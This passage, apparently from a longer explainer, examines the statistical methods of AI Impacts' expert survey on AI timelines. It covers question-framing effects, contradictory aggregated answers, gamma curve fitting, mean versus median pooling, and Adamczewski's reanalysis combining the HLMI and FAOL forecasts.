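The effect appears in the raw answers for HLMI and for retail salespeople, well within the years asked about, so the curves AI Impacts fits to the answers don't explain it in those cases. AI Impacts uses the curves to estimate when each respondent's probability reaches 50%, which someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years hasn't said. A curve with a long tail could put that year very late, but Adamczewski tried several types of curve and found that the choice made little difference to the aggregate forecast. Extrapolation matters much more for FAOL, where most of the fixed-years group's 50% years lie beyond the last year in the question.

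Researchers may also be reluctant to write down high probabilities, but this would explain only part of the difference between the two groups. Someone willing to name 2060 as the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely might hesitate to write "90%" beside 2060. That hesitation would delay forecasts only at high probabilities, yet the fixed-years group also put a 10% chance of HLMI twice as far in the future as the other group did. Not everyone avoided high numbers, either. More than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073.

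Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. In the fixed-years framing, such a person might write 50% beside every year, which would raise the group's probabilities for early years and lower them for late ones. This could help explain the HLMI answers for 40 years, but not those for 10 years. At 40 years, the fixed-years median is 50%, while a straight line through the other group's medians gives about 77%. At 10 years, the fixed-years group should have given higher probabilities than the other group, but it gave 10%, compared with about 23% on the same line.

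The fixed-years question is also easy to misread as asking about each period separately. Ruth, who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20, would then write 20% in the second blank, the chance she gives to the second decade alone. One sign of this mistake is three probabilities that add up to 100%. In 2023 AI Impacts discarded 117 such answers from 67 people who had, on another question, given probabilities that fell over time. But a respondent who made the same mistake and always wrote rising numbers, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, would have stayed in the data and seemed to expect HLMI later than she did. Misreading can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect the first blank, which covers only the next ten years.

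Another possible explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Respondents who see a list of 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that HLMI should arrive at some point over those decades and spread their probability across them. This would make their forecast later for an event they otherwise expect soon. Anchoring should make the FAOL forecast earlier, because the fixed-probabilities group put even odds 70 years away and the fixed-years list stops at 50. However, the fixed-years group also gave later forecasts for FAOL.

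Respondents could instead anchor on the probabilities. They may read "a small chance (10%)" as meaning the earliest year something could conceivably happen, and name a year by which they would give it only a 1% or 2% chance if asked directly. That would explain the early dates for low probabilities but not the doubled wait for a 50% chance.

The fixed-probabilities question also seems to imply that HLMI will become likely at some point. Respondents could write "never", which AI Impacts counted as 100 million years in 2023, but hardly anyone did. A single "never" among 850 people would add more than 100,000 years to the group's mean. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, so apparently nobody wrote "never" for that probability. The mean for a 90% chance was 457,000 years, which allows for about four "never" answers. "Never" was far more common in Müller and Bostrom's survey,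 which had a box for it. If respondents who doubt that HLMI will arrive name an ordinary year because the question seems to call for one, the fixed-probabilities dates are too early, and adding a "never" box should make them later.

People may instead start low when they have to come up with an unfamiliar number, and not go up far enough. This guess fits more of the answers because it would make the implied dates earlier when people give a number of years and later when they give a probability, for both HLMI and FAOL and at both 10% and 50%. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents how likely it is that HLMI will *not* be feasible within 40 years. If they start low there too, their answers will imply earlier dates than answers to the usual fixed-years question.

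The numbers people see can have a very large effect on their estimates. In a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people saw example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think something similar might affect AI researchers to some degree, though the researchers' expertise and quantitative training may protect them. The study makes anchoring in general more plausible, but it did not compare asking for a year with asking for a probability, so it can't show which framing distorts people's opinions more.

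### Does averaging cancel the error?

AI Impacts gives the two framings equal weight. Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether either is more accurate, so it seems fair to use both. Adamczewski argues that combining the answers is necessary to get useful results, as long as the separate results are also available. AI Impacts has always combined the two framings, and he says that anyone who objects to combining answers about tasks with answers about occupations should, to be consistent, object to this too.

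Pooling also does little harm to comparisons over time. If each wave splits its respondents evenly and the effect stays about the same size, a change in the combined date still reflects a change in the answers, even if every date is wrong.

A more ambitious defense is that one framing makes dates too early and the other makes them too late, so the errors cancel. That works only if the errors do go in opposite directions and are about equally large. The table shows, for four cases, how far the 2023 results would be from researchers' settled opinion about HLMI, assuming they have one.

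| Researchers' real wait for a 50% chance | Fixed probabilities (17 years) | Fixed years (34 years) | Combined (24 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years | correct | 17 years too late | 7 years too late |
| 24 years | 7 years too early | 10 years too late | correct |
| 34 years | 17 years too early | correct | 10 years too early |
| 45 years | 28 years too early | 11 years too early | 21 years too early |

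The survey shows only that the two framings give results 17 years apart, which is true in every row. If the real wait lies between the two results, combining them is a sensible precaution because it limits the error to 10 years instead of 17. But if both framings err in the same direction, as in the last row, the combined date is further off than the closer of the two.

The effect of pooling the two framings depends on why their answers differ. If people start low whichever number they have to supply, the errors push the date in opposite directions and at least partly cancel. If the fixed-probabilities question discourages people from answering "never", only that framing is biased, and the combined date is too early. If researchers avoid giving high probabilities, only the fixed-years framing is biased, and the combined date is too late.

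Many respondents may also have had no settled opinion. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion undefined or unstable when it depends this much on the question. A researcher who has never thought about when HLMI will arrive may form a view only when the questionnaire asks for one. In that case, 2047 is the average result of two ways of asking, not a measure of an opinion respondents already held. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

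Respondents type their numbers into text boxes and never see the curve that AI Impacts later fits to them. A future survey could show respondents the curve and what it implies in the other framing, then let them revise their answers. A respondent who entered the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years would see that these answers imply roughly a 77% chance of HLMI within 40 years, and could then say whether that matches their view.

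## Answers that contradict each other

The gap between the two framings is one of several conflicts in the ESPAI's results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the 2023 wave in *AI Impacts Survey*, summarized it under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Some of the conflicts are real, but others disappear once one checks who answered each question and exactly what it asked.

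### Individuals, groups and averages

A respondent contradicts herself if she gives HLMI a 40% chance within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. In 2023 AI Impacts discarded 555 such answers, about 3% of all answers about timing. They came from about 7% of respondents (206 people by one count in the paper by Grace and colleagues, 196 by another). Subtler contradictions are harder to catch, because each respondent sees only a small selection of the questions.

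The HLMI and FAOL groups got different questions, so they can disagree, as they do, without any respondent contradicting themselves. Many respondents would probably contradict themselves if they had to answer both.

Combining answers can even produce a contradiction that no respondent believes. Suppose three people each say when a household robot will be able to cook, when it will be able to clean, and when it will be able to do both.

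| | Cook | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2060 | 2060 |
| Ben | 2060 | 2030 | 2060 |
| Chloe | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2060 |

Each person's answers are consistent, since each gives "both" the later of their two dates. But according to the medians, robots will cook by 2030 and clean by 2030, yet won't do both until 2060. This happens because a different majority determines each median: Ana and Chloe for cooking, Ben and Chloe for cleaning, and Ana and Ben for both.

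The same thing happens in the real data. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and were told to make them add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues report medians among academics of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These total 75%, because the medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100% even when each person's answers do.

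This effect can make a whole look later than all of its parts. But if every respondent puts a part no later than the whole, the medians and mean curves will keep that order. When a survey's results put a part later than the whole, either some respondents were inconsistent or the groups who dated the two events had different views about them.

### Parts later than the whole

HLMI covers every task that workers do, so it can't arrive until machines can do all of them. But on Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, three items come after HLMI: the work of a surgeon, the work of an AI researcher, and the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics.

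Respondents' answers about tasks and occupations conflict even within a single profession. They expected a machine to be able to carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived, but to replace AI researchers only afterward.

The mathematical milestone is less clear-cut. It requires a machine to solve one of a list of long-standing problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", without further human input. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one when respondents answered.) Grace and colleagues say respondents expected the milestone about twenty years after an AI-written bestseller, which they dated to around 2030. That puts it at around 2050, slightly later than the 2047 forecast for HLMI.

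These two dates don't strictly contradict each other. HLMI requires machines to do better than human workers, and no human has proved the Riemann hypothesis. A machine could be better than every living mathematician at working on the problem and still fail to solve it.

But the delay shouldn't be long. Suppose mathematicians solve a problem from the list once every twenty years. Machines that do the same work better and more cheaply could put in ten times the effort, and if results rose in proportion to effort, the next solution would take about two years. So a consistent respondent could put the milestone a few years after HLMI but would struggle to justify fifty. She would also have to believe that mathematics is one of the last things machines will master, because HLMI arrives only once machines can do every task, and the last task could just as well be surgery or house wiring.

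A difference of a few years could also be chance. Only about 250 people estimated a date for each milestone. For a similar milestone, proving theorems worthy of a top journal, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the predicted date between 2022 and 2023 ran from seven years earlier to seven years later, though this was for one framing of the question and the 2022 sample was small. Grace and colleagues also warn that the questions about tasks, occupations and HLMI have different formats, which may influence the answers.

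AI Impacts assigns the HLMI question and the milestones to respondents independently, so about 170 people in the 2023 survey should have given dates for both HLMI and the open problem. The anonymized data are public, so anyone could check how many of them put the problem later than HLMI, and by how much.

The answers about extinction also seem to conflict. Different groups answered different versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When the question didn't specify how this would happen, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. When it specified that people had lost control of AI systems, 51% did, although loss of control is only one way it could happen. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, random variation alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of a contradiction. A third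 version asked only about the next hundred years, and 41% put the chance at 10% or more, which is consistent with the 47%. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Impacts Survey* found after reading the full questions that this time limit explained some of an apparent conflict, but thought it far-fetched that much of the risk was more than a century away.

### Later milestones, earlier HLMI

Between 2016 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier. According to Grace and colleagues, forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones from 2016 moved later in that period, and three moved earlier. This seems odd, because the narrower milestones are parts of what HLMI would have to do.

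The timing of the surveys may explain some of this. Suppose respondents in 2016 expected a machine to master some game by 2019, and one did so in 2020. The 2023 questionnaire would still have included the game, because AI Impacts kept the old milestones whether or not it thought machines had reached them. Respondents could only say how many years away the milestone was, so the earliest date they could give was 2023. With that answer, the forecast would seem to have slipped by four years, though the milestone was only one year late.

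A forecast date can also move later while the wait gets shorter. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2027, but the wait fell from nine years to four. The wait shortened for any milestone whose date moved later by less than seven years, the time between the surveys.

Even if milestones really are delayed, a researcher can consistently move her date for HLMI earlier. In 2016 she might have expected each skill to need its own specially designed program, and thought that a laundry-folding robot was six years away and that everything else would take until 2061. By 2023 there is no such robot, so she moves her date for it to 2028. But she has also seen a single language model write code, essays and translations, and concludes that the remaining skills need far fewer separate inventions than she had thought, so she moves HLMI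 to 2047.

If her short-range forecasts keep slipping, she has some reason to suspect that her long-range ones are too optimistic as well. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates a person gave for the milestones and for human-level AI, so it is doubtful that many respondents reasoned as she did. The predicted dates for 13 of 18 milestones in that survey had also moved earlier since 2016, so the slippage may depend partly on which survey one uses.

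### A date from past progress

Respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI has come toward human level give a third date to set against those for HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues project each estimate forward at a constant speed:

total years = years worked ÷ fraction covered

Suppose Lena has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it has come 40% of the way. The whole distance would take 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 years. Ten of those have passed, so 15 remain.

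It is unclear whether the median projection of 19 years is a total, like Lena's 25, or the years remaining, like her 15. The paper's formula gives the total, and the paper doesn't mention subtracting the years already worked. Grace and colleagues compare the 19 years with the 24-year wait for HLMI, which starts at the survey. If the 19 years start when each person began working in the area, the comparable number is lower. It might be around 14, since the median respondent had worked in the area for five years.

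If progress is speeding up, a projection that assumes a constant speed will be too late. Suppose Lena's area covered 10% of the distance in her first five years and 30% in the next five. At the recent speed of 6% a year, the remaining 60% would take ten years, not 15. If the speed tripled again, to 18% a year, it would take just over three years. Most respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the area, so Grace and colleagues call the 19 years an overestimate. For the 17% who thought the first half was faster, the projection is probably too early.

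The result also depends heavily on a fraction that nobody can measure. For someone with five years in an area, an answer of 20% gives a total of 25 years and an answer of 30% gives about 17. Three respondents answered zero. Because the calculation divides by the answer, AI Impacts replaced their zeros with a number so small that five years in an area gives a total of roughly 500 billion years. This substitution would make a mean useless but doesn't affect a median.

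The median projection of 19 years is shorter than the 24 years forecast for HLMI. That order is plausible, because half of the areas would still have some way to go at the median date. It isn't necessary, though, because some of the areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines could master every task even if many methods never came close to human level. Grace and colleagues therefore say only that a very large difference in either direction would have been surprising. The projection is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the 93 years forecast for FAOL. This is modest support for the HLMI date, since people who are optimistic about the future of their area are probably also generous in judging how far it has come.

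### One chance in X

The largest effect of wording was in a study outside the ESPAI, the Forecasting Research Institute's study by Karger and colleagues, where college graduates' extinction estimates differed almost a millionfold. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace explains that the group with the lower estimates first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

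AI researchers who write "5%" may therefore mean something far smaller. Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. She argues that someone who believed in a chance of 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they also meant minuscule chances. She would also expect people who have thought a lot about AI to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but in 2023 they gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. (Worried people may simply think about it more.) She also knows of only one study that found the effect, and says the lower answers may not be more reliable.

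Her point about whole numbers assumes that respondents have a definite figure in mind and round it. A person who feels only that the risk is small but worth taking seriously has no such figure, and might write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another.

This problem is more likely to affect the low probabilities that many respondents gave for FAOL in the next few decades than the forecasts of HLMI, because someone who means one in a million might write a low percentage but wouldn't write 50%.

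### What inconsistent answers can still tell us

When two forecasts of the same event conflict, at least one is wrong by at least half the gap between them. If HLMI and FAOL amount to the same thing, then one of the two dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 and 2116, must be at least 34 years from the correct year for a 50% chance.

A bigger survey wouldn't reduce that error. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, which works because some people guess too high and others too low. But when the wording makes answers too late, it tends to do so for everyone who reads it, so adding respondents would make the average more precise but still too late.

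Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a respondent who put every task, every job and HLMI in the year 2500 would never contradict himself. The contradictions also don't mean that the answers are arbitrary. Respondents put writing simple Python code within a few years and proving publishable theorems decades away, whereas arbitrary answers would have put all the milestones at about the same date.

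A flawed question can also reveal changes over time, just as two bathroom scales that disagree by ten kilos can both show that someone is losing weight. But the HLMI and FAOL dates didn't always move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed, while someone who saw only the question about occupations would have concluded that researchers had become much more pessimistic about the pace of AI.

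## How individual answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates a date such as 2047 by turning each respondent's three answers into a curve, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches one half. Another analyst could reasonably do any of these steps differently, and the choice can change the date by anywhere from very little to decades.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

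Some answers have to be corrected or converted to numbers before they can be combined. A respondent to the 2023 survey who writes "2033" when asked for a number of years evidently means ten, so AI Impacts subtracts the survey year. In 2022, AI Impacts replaced the answer "never" with the latest year any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues say the size of that number had little effect on the 2023 results.

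The answers can't be averaged directly because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. A full curve for each person solves this by giving a probability for every year. It also helps with comparing surveys over time because, as Adamczewski points out, the fixed-years question counts from the date of the survey, so "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one wave and 2033 in the next.

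For each respondent AI Impacts uses a *gamma distribution*, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The probability of arrival within *t* years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The fraction in front, which contains the gamma function Γ, only ensures that the curve ends at 100%. Each respondent's curve has its own *scale* θ and *shape* k. Doubling θ doubles the time the curve takes to reach any given probability. The shape determines how the chance of arrival in the coming year changes over time if human-level AI has not yet arrived. That chance stays constant if k is 1, starts at zero and grows if k is above 1, and starts high and falls if k is below 1.

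To fit the curve, a program searches for the k and θ that bring it as close as possible to the respondent's three points. If the respondent gives probability p₁ by year t₁, p₂ by t₂ and p₃ by t₃, the program minimizes the squared error

E = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Ruth, the imaginary respondent from 2023, gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 27 is about as close to those answers as any gamma curve can get, and it gives 14%, 47% and 94%. The fitted curve reaches 50% at 32 years, although she answered 30.

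An error of two years is harmless, but some fits are much worse. Adamczewski estimates informally that more than 15% are extremely poor. When the curve can't match all three answers, it tends to match two and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years. The fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

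The squared error is to blame, because it treats a miss of ten percentage points the same way everywhere on the scale. Turning someone's 90% into almost 100% costs no more than turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski argues for a different measure, the *log loss*:

L = −Σ [pⱼ log F(tⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ) log(1 − F(tⱼ))]

Log loss heavily penalizes a fitted curve that is nearly certain when the respondent wasn't. Even a perfect fit has some log loss, but the loss above that minimum is about 26 times as large when the curve gives 99.98% for a respondent's 90% as when it gives 60% for a respondent's 50%.

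### The mean curve

Once every respondent has a curve, AI Impacts averages them. With *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

and the 50% year is the one in which F(t) = 1/2. For HLMI in 2023, *n* was 1,714 and the average reached one half 24 years after the survey.

Suppose someone picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's forecast. The mean curve gives the probability, before the draw, that the event will have happened by each year. This is a sensible way to combine forecasts for a reader who thinks some of the respondents are about right but has no idea which.

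A survey with three respondents shows the effect of averaging. The curves for Nadia, Piotr and Wen all have k = 1, which makes them *exponential* distributions, and they reach 50% at 10, 30 and 200 years. For an exponential distribution that reaches 50% at *m* years, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and compares three ways of combining the curves.

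| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Piotr | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Wen | 30 | 200 | 664 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Median of the probabilities | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.7 | 32 | 85 |

After 31 years, Nadia's curve is at 88%, Piotr's at 51% and Wen's at 10%, for a mean of about 50%. The mean curve reaches 50% at almost the same time as Piotr's, but it reaches 10% sooner and 90% about two and a half centuries later.

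The early part of the mean curve comes mostly from Nadia. The average reaches 10% after 3.4 years, when the three probabilities add up to 30 percentage points, and Nadia's probability accounts for 21 of them. The late part depends on Wen. The other two are practically certain that human-level AI will arrive within a few centuries, but the average can't reach 90% until Wen's probability reaches 70%, which takes 348 years. The mean curve's 90% point is therefore about 100 times as far away as its 10% point, compared with about 22 times for each person.

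This widening happens whenever respondents disagree about the date. The variance of the mean curve, a standard measure of its spread, is the average of the respondents' own variances plus the variance of their average waits. In this example the second part, which comes from disagreement, is about a third of the total. Even if each respondent were almost sure of a date, the mean curve would be wide as long as the dates differed. So a wide aggregate forecast doesn't show that the typical researcher is very unsure.

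Respondents who doubt that the event will ever happen have a similar effect at the late end. If one in five were certain that it never would, the mean curve could not rise above 80%. Something like this seems to happen with FAOL. When Adamczewski reran the original procedure on the 2023 answers, the mean curve reached 50% in 2110 (Grace and colleagues had published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a large minority's are not, which keeps the average down.

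### Taking the median instead

For each year, one can also take the median, or middle, of the respondents' probabilities. This is the probability that a person in the middle of the group would give for that year. In the example, Piotr is always in the middle, so the median curve is his.

Another option is to take the median of everyone's 50% year. This gives only a date, not a curve, and here the result is again Piotr's 30 years. Adamczewski suspected that taking the median of the probabilities and taking the median of the years always give the same curve, but he had no proof. This can be proved for an odd number of respondents with steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents give 2050 at least 50%. Those are the people whose 50% year is 2050 or earlier, so this is also exactly when the median 50% year is 2050 or earlier.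 The same reasoning works for any other year and any other probability.

With an even number of respondents, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so the median of the years and the median of the probabilities can give different dates. If only Nadia and Piotr had answered, the median of their 50% dates would be 20 years away, but the median of their probabilities would reach 50% after about 16.5 years. In a survey of hundreds, the two middle answers are so close together that this hardly matters.

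Taking the mean of the years would be much worse. Nadia, Piotr and Wen's 50% points average 80 years, long after two of the three expect the event. In the real data, a single "never" would outweigh all the other answers.

The median limits the effect of such outliers because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. If Wen changed her 50% point from 200 years to 2,000, the median curve would stay the same, but the mean curve's 50% point would move from 31 to 36 years and its 90% point from 348 to about 3,470. This stability is an advantage unless Wen knows something the others don't.

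The median can also be unstable when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose 101 people give an event a 98% chance by some year and 100 people give it 2%. The median is 98%, which makes the group sound almost certain, while the mean is about 50%. If one person switches camps, the median falls to 2% and the mean barely moves. Adamczewski found such a split in the answers about FAOL for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one. The answers about HLMI were skewed but did not split this way in any year he examined.

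The two kinds of average are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate", although that year comes from the mean curve. The error matters little here because the two methods give very similar 50% years for HLMI, but it would matter more for a claim about the 10% or 90% year.

### Averaging the odds

The third method averages odds. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or F/(1 − F) in general. The method multiplies all the respondents' odds together, takes the *n*th root of the product, and converts the result back into a probability. This is their *geometric mean*:

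O(t) = (Π Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)))^(1/n), and F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the ordinary mean to differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski gives an example of two forecasters, one who says 1% and one who says 10%. Their ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first forecaster lowers her answer to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean of odds measures the balance of opinion when each person's confidence is taken at face value.

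The geometric mean of odds takes confidence at face value, so one very confident person can shift the result earlier or later. In the table, it reaches 90% after 85 years, earlier than Piotr does, even though Wen is then only at about 25%. Nadia by then considers the event more than 99% likely, and her odds of about 350 to 1 outweigh Wen's doubts. If Wen's 50% point moved to 2,000 years, the combined 50% point would move from 32 to 49 years, a much bigger change than in the mean curve.

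For a question about the next hundred years, combining the same three people's answers would give 73% with the mean, 90% with the median and 94% with the geometric mean of odds.

Adamczewski could not apply the pure geometric mean of odds to the ESPAI. In almost every year, some respondents' fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values. One respondent at exactly 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the group's result is also 0%. One at 100% makes the group's result 100%, and if there is one of each, the result is undefined. More precise arithmetic wouldn't fully solve this, because many respondents wrote 0% or 100% themselves.

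One way around the problem is to *winsorize* the probabilities, which means replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme ones, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. Adamczewski did not use this method for his main forecast because the choice of limits is arbitrary and strongly affects the result, but he did use it to examine the ordinary mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean of the probabilities was roughly the same as the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. By this comparison, using the ordinary mean amounts to distrusting any probability more extreme than those limits. He finds this odd, since the survey asks half of its respondents for their 10% and 90% years. But someone who suspects that people who write 0.1% are badly overconfident may be glad that such answers have so little influence on the mean.

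### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Most of these comparisons come from Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 wave, which AI Impacts published in December 2024. He wrote new code because the original analysis relied on notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts announced the code as open source in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so anyone who disagrees with a choice in the analysis can change it and rerun the code.

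He made four changes. He fitted more flexible curves, took the median instead of the mean, combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, and showed how widely the respondents' curves vary. The table shows the results beside those of the original method.

| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
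| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The type of curve mattered least. He objected that nobody had given a reason for using the gamma distribution, and he replaced it with curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's answers. His method for producing these curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results. He also tried the Weibull distribution, another family of curves used for waiting times, and the *generalized gamma*, which has a third parameter but still seemed unable to match every set of three answers. He fitted the traditional families both with squared error and with log loss.

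None of this made more than a small difference to the aggregate forecast. That is surprising given how many individual fits are poor, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why. A likely reason is that most of the fits are acceptable, and errors in different directions may also partly cancel across hundreds of respondents. The bad fits would still mislead anyone who used the fitted curves to study individual respondents, for instance to find who considers HLMI nearly certain this century.

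Switching from the mean to the median matters much more, but mainly at the two ends of the curve. For HLMI, FAOL and each of the four named occupations, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, as in the example with Nadia, Piotr and Wen. The median gives less weight to the people who expect a very long wait, so the 80% year in the table moved earlier, from 2110 for HLMI alone to 2103, even though adding the much later answers about FAOL should push it later.

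The choice between mean and median changes how wide the forecast looks but has little effect on the year by which it gives a 50% chance. Adamczewski reports that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL separate, his method gives 50% years very similar to the published ones. The move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come almost entirely from combining the two questions.

He is most confident about showing the range of responses, which doesn't change the aggregate forecast. He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in combining HLMI and FAOL, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He calls the mean a reasonable option and chose the median for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

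Earlier charts drew a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves behind the aggregate, along with a 95% confidence band. The band was calculated with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the respondents and recalculates the mean curve. A band that held 95% of the individual curves would be far wider, covering almost the entire chart. Adamczewski shades only the middle half, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, because wider ranges covered too much of the chart to be informative.

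His median curve gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, but the middle half of the experts' answers runs from 1% to 60%. A quarter of the experts therefore consider automation by then almost impossible, while another quarter consider it more likely than not. For 2103, the curve gives 80%, and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

He recommends against reducing the forecast to one year. He suggests saying that the median expert sees a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Giving two dates shows that the forecast is spread out. He admits that "the median expert" is a simplification, since respondents weren't asked about 2048 or 2103. The curve also may not be any one person's. Real respondents' curves cross, unlike the three in the example, so different people are in the middle in different years.

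The new summary, "20% by 2048", combines the 2023 survey's answers about HLMI with its answers about FAOL, which gave later dates. The figure "50% by 2047" comes from the same survey but uses only the HLMI answers. A reader who compares the two could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers have become much more pessimistic.

### Should one forecast cover both questions?

To combine the two questions, Adamczewski pools all the individual curves before taking the median. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so he resamples the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight.

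His first argument for doing this is that the two definitions are similar enough to treat as two wordings of the same question. He also thinks that readers will remember only one date whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people pick whichever suits them. In practice they pick HLMI. He looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint on the 2023 survey, and seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both. This is a small sample from the first two pages of search results, but it suggests that the later date, FAOL, is rarely reported.

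One objection to combining the two questions is that they may not be about the same event. If respondents think an occupation is more than a bundle of tasks, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast for either event. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so that assumption applies to only half of the combined forecast.

Adamczewski's comparison with the two question formats, which AI Impacts already pools, doesn't answer this objection. Both formats use the same definition of the same event, so a difference in the event can't explain why their answers differ. It might explain why the answers for HLMI and FAOL differ.

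Even if both questions describe the same event, equal weights are hard to justify. The FAOL answers deserve more weight if people asked about "every task" forget the hard ones, and less if people asked about occupations are thinking of employers and regulators. Equal weights suit a reader who has no view on this. The choice of weights changes the combined date a lot, because the two dates are about 70 years apart.

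Pooling also changes what the shaded range means. Part of the spread from 1% to 60% for 2048 arises because some people were asked about tasks and others about occupations. Adamczewski accepts that one could reasonably object to calling all of the spread disagreement among experts. If everyone had answered the same question in the same format, the range would probably have been narrower, though still wide. Among only those who answered about HLMI in the fixed-years format, the middle 70% of answers for the chance within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%.

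A reasonable compromise is to publish the combined forecast alongside the two separate ones, which he also wants kept available. The separate dates are more useful for following the trend because every earlier wave reported them. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later surveys, but Portfolio still gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL in the 2024 wave. The 50% years for the separate questions depend little on the type of curve or the choice between mean and median, so a change of method is unlikely to explain much of the move from 2047 to 2042.

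## Who is invited and who answers

AI Impacts can average only the answers it receives. In 2023 it contacted only part of the field, and about one in seven of those researchers answered. The result could misrepresent AI researchers' views for three reasons. The *sampling frame*, the list of people to invite, may leave out researchers who think differently. People who ignore the invitation may hold different views from those who accept it, which causes *nonresponse bias*. Respondents may also skip questions or give up partway.

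### The list of authors

AI Impacts lists everyone who published in the previous year at its chosen venues, which have numbered six since 2023, and writes individually to every author whose address it can find. Because the rule is mechanical, nobody has to judge who counts as an expert. The list also gives a known number of invitations, which is needed to calculate a response rate. Playtech describes who took part in the Cybernews poll but not who could have.

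One paper is enough to get on AI Impacts' list, so a doctoral student with a first publication counts as much as a professor. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of people who write for, review for or organize such conferences, gives a rough idea of the mix of researchers. Of its respondents, 82.8% were academics and 22.7% worked in industry, and some did both. About half of the academics were PhD students and a third were professors.

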